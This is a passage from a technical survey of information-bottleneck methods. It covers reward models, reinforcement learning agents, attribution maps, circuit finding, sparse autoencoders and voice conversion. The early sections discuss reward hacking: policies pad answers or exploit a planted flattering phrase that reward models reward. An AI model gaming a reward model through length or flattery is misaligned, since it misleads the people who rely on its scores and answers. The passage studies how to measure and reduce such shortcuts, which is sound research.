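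Spurious features disappeared after the bottleneck, while features relevant to safety survived but became weaker. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the ordinary model had a higher average score than the best bottlenecked one. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialized safety auditors with weaker general judgment.

The 2025 follow-up to InfoRM found the opposite on RewardBench, with gains of 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on four language models. Training data may explain the difference, because the follow-up trained on helpfulness as well as harmlessness. As with any classifier, the training target determines which information is surplus, so a model trained on safety preferences is less likely to keep what distinguishes a clear explanation from a muddled one.

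The 100 percent figure applies to features that a sparse autoencoder can find separately. If length and helpfulness both move the code in the same direction, an autoencoder trained on the code might find one feature that looks like "good answer". Length would then be missing from the list of features but would still raise the score.

### Why a predictive shortcut survives

Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 80 percent of the time, and a long answer over an equally correct short one 70 percent of the time. If the two preferences add up, these scores fit their choices:

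| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and long | 2.23 |
| Correct and short | 1.39 |
| Wrong and long | 0.85 |
| Wrong and short | 0 |

If the four kinds are equally common, a code needs 2 bits to tell them apart. It can still do so after dropping everything else, including the topic and language, but that doesn't stop the policy from padding.

If the code can take only three values, merging the middle two kinds of answer adds the least error, because their scores are closest. The reward model then scores a wrong, long answer the same as a correct, short one, so the tighter limit has made the shortcut more harmful. With only two values, the best code keeps correctness and drops length, but if the 80 and 70 percent were swapped, it would keep length instead.

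A bottleneck therefore removes the information that predicts preferences least per bit, and the loss does not distinguish length from legitimate reasons for a preference. In practice, length has a further advantage because a network can measure it far more easily than it can check correctness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that in ordinary reward models, length survives compression into a single score because it is easier to represent than conciseness.

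Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, ran an experiment that tests this. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80 percent of their training pairs and varied how often it was the chosen one. They then put the phrase on the rejected answer in every test pair and measured how often each reward model still preferred the other answer:

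| Share of phrases on the chosen answer in training | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

A reward model that ignored the phrase would be about equally accurate in every row. InfoRM's accuracy falls by 7.9 points from the first row to the last, and the ordinary model's by 11.0. The bottleneck apparently weakened the shortcut by only about a quarter, even though the phrase in the last row supplies less than 0.1 bits about the average choice. The exact fraction is uncertain. In a version with fewer contaminated pairs, InfoRM's accuracy on unaltered test pairs varied by about 4 points between training sets, which suggests substantial chance variation.

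The last column is Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, which penalizes information about a named shortcut instead of information in general. It applies a form of the adversarial removal that Chou and colleagues used on voices to the reward model's hidden vectors, and it too left some dependence on the phrase. DIR lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.53 to 0.47. The chosen answers in the training data for that experiment were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens compared with 707), so comparing average lengths would not have exposed this correlation.

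Policies trained with DIR averaged 66.2 percent on nine benchmarks, while those trained with InfoRM averaged 62.8 percent, no better than the policy before RLHF. Excluding one trivia test reduces DIR's lead from 3.4 points to 0.7.

DIR also requires the designer to name the shortcut, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one trait can shift the policy toward a correlated one. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* instead specifies what the reward should depend on, by computing it from human-readable concepts. As with other concept models, a shortcut could still leak through the concept scores.

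### Why reward is a harder target than a label

A bottleneck is harder to train in a policy learned directly from reward, as in games or robotics, than in a classifier. A classifier's labels give the right output for every example, while a reward only rates what the agent did and is often sparse. In a maze with 20 left-or-right junctions and a reward only at the exit, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Before the first success, the reward provides no training signal for encoding anything, but the penalty on information applies at every step. The code can therefore collapse until it carries almost no information, before the agent has learned what it needs to encode.

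In reinforcement learning, the training data also depend on the policy. A classifier trains on the same images however it encodes them, but an agent that turns left sees different rooms from one that turns right. A representation that was adequate for the first rooms may lack information the agent needs later. An agent can also reduce its information penalty by staying in places where it needs little information, whether or not that helps with the task.

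Finally, β now sets the penalty per bit in points of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 without changing β therefore makes the penalty a tenth as strong relative to the reward.

### Information about the goal

*InfoBot* (2019) limits how much an agent's actions depend on its goal. The agent sees its current state S and a goal G, such as the location it has to reach, and learns to maximize

average reward − β I(A;G|S)

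where A is the action. The policy receives the state separately, so only the goal has to pass through the noisy code.

Suppose a corridor takes ten steps and ends in a junction, and the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. An agent that walks down the middle and consults the goal only at the junction uses 1 bit of information about the goal in total. An agent that walks along the wall on the goal's side reaches the goal just as well, but its actions reveal the goal throughout the corridor. If a penalty on this information is applied at each step, the second agent's total penalty is up to ten times as large. The penalty therefore favors the first agent's behavior, and walking down the middle also works for goals the agent has never had.

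The KL penalty is high at junctions and low elsewhere, so it can be used to find where decisions matter. In new environments, InfoBot rewards the agent for visiting places where the penalty is high. This helps when rewards are sparse, because the agent has something to look for before it has reached any goal. It works only if the agent learned in the first environment to recognize junctions that look similar in the new one.

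The paper notes that its objective is not quite an information bottleneck, because it maximizes reward rather than information about a target. The two objectives would match in imitation learning, where the target is the correct action.

### Information that separates imitation from demonstration

In adversarial imitation, an agent learns from recordings of someone else's behavior. A discriminator learns to tell the recordings from the agent's own attempts, and the agent gets more reward the better it fools the discriminator. If the discriminator becomes perfect too early, every attempt gets the same low reward, and the agent can't learn which attempts were closer to the recordings.

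*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) keeps the discriminator from perfectly separating recordings from the agent's attempts by limiting the information between what the discriminator observes and its internal code. The label "recording or attempt" carries at most 1 bit, so the limit has to be below 1 bit to guarantee mistakes. With a limit of 0.28 bits and equal numbers of recordings and attempts, Fano's inequality caps the discriminator's accuracy at 80 percent. Some attempts then look more like the recordings than others, so the agent can improve step by step. The paper reports that agents learned movements, such as running, directly from video and did substantially better than with earlier adversarial methods.

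The limit controls how certain the discriminator can be but not which cue it uses. The discriminator could still rely on a shortcut such as the background, which gives the agent no guidance because the agent can't change it.

The same bottleneck can help recover a reward function from demonstrations. The paper reports that these functions are simpler and that agents can retrain on them in new settings. That would be useful in a reward model, which also has to score behavior unlike its training data.

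### Information over time

An ordinary bottleneck penalizes the information taken from each observation separately, even if the agent could have predicted it. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) penalizes only the information that the agent did not predict from its previous code and action. The agent jointly learns a policy and a model that predicts its future codes.

A robot needs 10 bits to identify which of 1,024 equally likely cells it occupies. An ordinary bottleneck counts those 10 bits at every step, for a total of 1,000 bits over 100 steps. If the penalty instead counts only what the robot can't predict from its previous cell, a robot that moves reliably needs 10 bits at the start and almost none afterward. On a slippery floor, where each step ends in one of four cells at random, it needs 2 more bits per step. The penalty therefore also affects where the robot goes, because a firm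 route requires less information than a slippery one.

The method achieved about five times the return (total reward) of a standard information bottleneck at the same bitrate. Both agents were restricted, so this doesn't show that compression improves on an unrestricted agent. The paper also reports that the compressed policies were more robust than alternatives and generalized well to new tasks. An agent that can predict its next observation can act on that prediction when a sensor briefly fails, but a preference for predictability could also make it avoid places it should inspect.

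Prediction plays a different part in *Reasoning as Compression* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a language model's written reasoning. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus β times the cost of the reasoning:

cost = Σ −log Q(token | earlier tokens of the reasoning)

Here Q is a language model that reads the reasoning without the question. A token counts as 1 bit if Q gives it a probability of 1/2, and as 10 bits if Q gives it a probability of 1/1,024. A limit on length would count both tokens the same. The part of the model that writes the answer still sees the question, so the reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

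The average penalty is an upper bound on the information the reasoning carries about the question, but the bound can be loose. If the model picks at random between two equally good phrasings, the choice adds to the penalty even though it carries no information about the question. Predictable filler adds almost nothing to the penalty, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee short reasoning.

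## Adding a bottleneck to a trained model

Codebooks, parity layers and Murphy's noisy attention heads all require training the network with the bottleneck in place. That may be too expensive, and researchers can't settle questions about a network already in use by studying a retrained one. They can instead freeze the trained model and attach a bottleneck by adding noise to its activations, training a new code on them, or projecting them onto fewer dimensions. They can use the bottleneck to find out what the model encodes or to filter what the next component receives. The model's representation doesn't change, so anyone who removes the bottleneck regains access to all of it.

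### Measuring with noise

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a network's output. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure this contribution in bits, by finding how much of an image classifier's internal activity they can replace with noise while keeping the right answer. To explain one image, they take these steps:

1. Choose a layer whose values still correspond to places in the image, and estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each value over many images.
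2. Replace each value r with λr + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.
3. Start with every λ at about 0.993, then adjust them all to minimize the classification loss plus β times the information cost. This takes ten steps, each with ten noisy copies of the image.
4. Add up the cost of all the values at each position, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

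The information cost of one value, in nats, is the usual KL divergence from pure noise:

KL = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² − 1] + ½λ²(r − μ)²/σ²

For a value one standard deviation from its mean, the KL penalty is 0 bits at λ = 0, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, and 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. As in VIB, the average penalty is an upper bound on the information the noisy value carries about r. For example, if r is Gaussian and λ is fixed at 0.5, the average penalty is 0.64 bits, but the noisy value carries only 0.5 bits.

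The penalty is an upper bound on the information that passes through the bottleneck, so a region that scores zero passes none, and the classifier can give the right answer without it. The classifier may still use that region when no noise is added. In a picture of two monkeys, for example, the mask might keep one and discard the other.

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, against ten baselines. One test used photographs with a box drawn around the object. If the box contained n pixels, they checked how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. For ResNet-50 the share was 62.0 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for the best competing method and 16.7 percent for random scores. The advantage was much smaller in another test, where they erased image tiles in order of their scores and tracked the classifier's confidence. One competitor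 did slightly better in that test on ResNet-50 with larger tiles (0.577 compared with 0.573).

A second network, trained to predict the mask directly, gives a map without fitting anything to the new image. It found objects less well than the per-input method, at 48.4 percent. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the per-input method to a pretrained transformer and adds up the information penalty for each token to give that token a score.

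### Finding circuits in a language model

Researchers can use the same noise to identify which components of a language model matter for a task. A circuit is a small set of components that is enough to perform the task. Many methods for finding circuits replace one component's activation at a time with its activation on a corrupted prompt, which researchers have to design for each task. Testing components separately can also miss attention heads that compensate for each other.

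Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, add noise to all the heads at once. Each head has its own λ, and training adjusts all of them together to minimize

KL between the original and the noisy model's outputs + β · information cost

They then keep the heads with the highest λ. A second version assigns a λ to each connection between components. The cost for each component is the formula above. (The paper's combined formula doesn't follow from it, and as printed takes the logarithm of a negative number.)

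They tested the method mainly on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, with two previously studied tasks. In the first, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the model should continue with "Mary". In the second, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a number above 41. The main baseline was ACDC, which removes connections one after another and measures the effect.

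On the names task, IBCircuit matched the heads in the published circuit better than the other methods did. Its small circuits also gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one, although other methods did better with more than 90 heads. On the years task, ACDC matched the published circuit better and worked better with few heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers.

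Selecting connections worked better than selecting heads. IBCircuit outperformed ACDC and a gradient-based method, edge attribution patching, on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), it kept between 30,000 and 70,000 of 2,235,025 connections, or about 1.3 to 3.1 percent, and favored the correct name by a larger margin than edge attribution patching did. That is still far too many connections for a person to read as an explanation.

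Training without the information penalty made the node-level circuits for the names task slightly worse, while training with only that penalty made them much worse, so most of the result comes from matching the model's output. The method avoids corrupted prompts only during the search. To test the circuits, Bian and colleagues replaced everything outside them with activations from corrupted prompts, which had other names or a starting year ending in 01.

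A head's λ shows that its output matters for the task but not what the output contains. To find out what it contains, researchers usually train a new code.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction belongs to one unit of the code:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the activation vector, h contains the strengths of the units, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most units at zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the K strongest units, so it needs no penalty.

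The code is much wider than the vector it describes. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model with vectors of 2,304 numbers, a typical autoencoder has 73,728 units, of which perhaps 80 are active at once. The extra width is meant to give each feature in superposition its own unit. Specifying which 80 of the 73,728 units are active takes about 900 bits, and their unrounded strengths can carry more information.

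The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, whereas the language model learned to predict text. The problem with reconstruction objectives therefore returns, because squared error favors high-variance directions even if later layers don't use them.

### Preserving the output instead

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues changed the training objective. They inserted the rebuilt vector into the frozen model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder to keep the model's output probabilities the same. A third version added a loss for differences in the activations of later layers. The table compares three autoencoders trained on activations from the middle of GPT-2 small, chosen because they affect the model's prediction loss by similar amounts. Without an autoencoder, that loss is 3.139.

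| | Ordinary | End-to-end | End-to-end, with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per token | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Units in use over the dataset | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active units as the end-to-end one, so many of its units evidently encoded details that hardly affected the output. Braun and colleagues found one such detail, a direction in a later layer that the ordinary version reproduced faithfully and the third version did not.

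A serious weakness of the end-to-end version is that, although it preserved the output, activations in the later layers were far from the original ones, so the model may have reached the same answer by a different computation. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different units. Adding the loss on later layers largely fixed both problems but required a few more active units. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary autoencoder.

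Most of the benefit of end-to-end training can be achieved in less time. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on reconstruction and added the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, out of 500 million in the main comparison. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the increase in prediction loss. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the training time, except when only 20 units could be active. A rank-2 correction to the autoencoder's weights captured more than half of the gain, which suggests that much of the error in ordinary autoencoders has a simple common cause.

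Better predictions didn't reliably produce better units. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, the short fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others. Fully end-to-end autoencoders with a similar prediction loss did clearly worse on several tests. One of those tests, RAVEL, checks whether an experimenter can change one fact about something, such as a city's location, without changing others, such as its language.

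Karvonen offers two explanations. The first is that end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, so each batch contains many related examples, whereas ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts. The second is that the model's real features may be more entangled than the features that score well on the benchmark, so the lower-scoring autoencoder could be the more faithful one. Raising the batch size from 2 texts to 32 during fine-tuning hardly changed the scores, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. The second is hard to test because nobody knows the real features.

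*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to work with a fixed autoencoder. This also recovers lost performance, but the autoencoder's units then describe the adjusted model rather than the original.

### Are the units faithful and useful?

Sparse autoencoders often miss the real features in tests where those features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 units and the correct average number of active units. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these three recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features,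 which shows that the task was possible.

With realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other designs found 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of these were the most common features. Yet the autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance, which would normally be considered reasonably good reconstruction.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, the units' output directions stayed at random starting values. In another, they could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's weights instead. The overall comparison was:

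| | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the autoencoders. A partly random autoencoder can still learn a lot. A unit held at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start, and when the output directions are fixed, the encoder can still learn to detect concepts. But 0.6 is below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required to count a feature as found in the artificial data. An autoencoder can therefore get good scores with units that point well away from the model's features.

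Evidence is also mixed on whether the same units reappear in repeated runs. Braun and colleagues found similar units in two runs of an ordinary autoencoder, while Korznikov and colleagues cite later studies that found high sensitivity to the starting weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

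In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Cunningham proposes using such differences between runs as a filter. Cunningham trained eight autoencoders to compress strings of binary digits into half as many numbers, with a loss that tied each number to one digit from the first half of the string. The autoencoders stored the second half in small variations of those numbers. Cunningham then froze the eight decoders and trained a new encoder, sending its code to a randomly chosen decoder in each batch. Because each decoder had been trained with a different way of storing the second half, the new code conveyed the first half but mostly lost the second. Stopping training early would have had the same effect in this toy problem, because the networks learned the second half more slowly. The filter would fail if two networks happened to store the extra information in the same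 way.

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in practical use. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than alternatives on downstream tasks or generalized poorly. Karvonen points to work on tracing a model's computations in which the autoencoders' reconstruction error was often among the largest contributors to the result. He also reports that a 2025 attempt to replace all of a model's MLP layers with related sparse codes matched the original output only about half the time, even on fairly simple behavior. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for suggesting what a model might represent, but those suggestions need separate testing, as do Liu and Shukla's findings about reward models.

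### A low-rank filter for speech

Sometimes a few linear dimensions of a frozen representation are enough. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *LinearVC*, converted voices using features from WavLM, a speech model trained without labels, which describes every 20 milliseconds of sound with 1,024 numbers. They matched each moment of one person's speech with the most similar moment of every other person's, which gave them roughly the same sounds in many voices. They then split the features of each speaker k into two factors:

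Xₖ ≈ C Sₖ

The matrix C holds the content and is the same for all speakers. Sₖ is a linear map that turns this content into speaker k's features. Singular value decomposition finds the best factors for any chosen rank r, which is the width of C. Converting a recording means applying the pseudoinverse of the source speaker's map and then the target speaker's map.

Speech was intelligible with very few dimensions. A speech recognizer got less than 4 percent of the characters wrong at r = 16 and made the fewest errors at r = 24. Conversions at low rank didn't sound enough like the target speaker, partly because a low rank restricts the output voice as well as the content. Similarity improved as the rank rose, but fell again above a rank of 200. Kamper and colleagues think it fell because information about the source speaker was leaking into C, though they didn't test C for it directly.

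They chose r = 100 as a compromise. At that rank, the error rate was 2.5 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the original recordings, and listeners rated the converted speech about as highly as speech from a version with no rank limit.

At a rank of 100, the code has 5,000 numbers per second of speech, as many as the whole spectrogram that AutoVC compresses to 125, so its small width can't explain the separation on its own. Much of the separation comes from the matched recordings, because C has to fit every speaker at once, so the voice has to go into the separate maps. WavLM's features also made the task easy. Even when Kamper and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections of the original 1,024 dimensions, the conversion was nearly as good as with an unrestricted linear map.

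A component that receives only C gets less information about the speaker, but WavLM's own features still contain the voice. Using C to protect speakers' identities would require keeping those features private and checking C with a strong speaker probe.

### Disturbances the model never met

The main objection to these methods is that they test a frozen model in conditions it never encountered in training. If adding noise changes the output, the model may have lost information it needed, or the unfamiliar activations may have disrupted it in some other way.

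Schulz and colleagues reduce this problem by matching the noise to each value's mean and variance, but the match is imperfect. With λ fixed at 0.5, the mixture of signal and noise has only half the original variance. The noise is also independent for each value, whereas neighboring values in a real image are related.

An output that survives a disturbance is easier to interpret than one that changes, because it shows that the model could do without the missing information. But optimizing the disturbance can undermine even this conclusion. When Schulz and colleagues fitted a mask to each image, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0 percent to 98.4 percent at their preferred β. They explain that the mask had removed evidence against the correct class. This was possible because the fitting used the correct label, so the choice of what to hide conveyed information about the answer that the measured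 number of bits doesn't include. For more than a fifth of the images, the map therefore explains a correct answer that the original network didn't give.

Their second network, which predicts the mask without using the label, doesn't have this problem, and accuracy with its masks was 66.0 percent at the same β. IBCircuit also largely avoids the problem because it is optimized to match the model's own output instead of the correct answer. It also uses one set of λ values for every prompt in a task, so the values can't encode the answer to each prompt.

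For sparse autoencoders, the loss on later layers directly addresses the objection, since it penalizes the model for reaching the same output through unfamiliar activations. Replacing activations with ones from other real prompts, as Bian and colleagues did in their tests, also keeps each activation realistic, although the combination may never occur naturally. The objection matters less for a filter such as LinearVC, where listeners can judge the converted speech directly, but it still applies to claims about how WavLM organizes content and voice.

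Retraining the network on disturbed inputs would make those inputs familiar to it. Schulz and colleagues mention an evaluation method that does this by training a new classifier on images with the highest-scoring pixels removed. But the new classifier may learn to rely on other pixels, so its accuracy reflects the information left in the images, which the original classifier may never have used.
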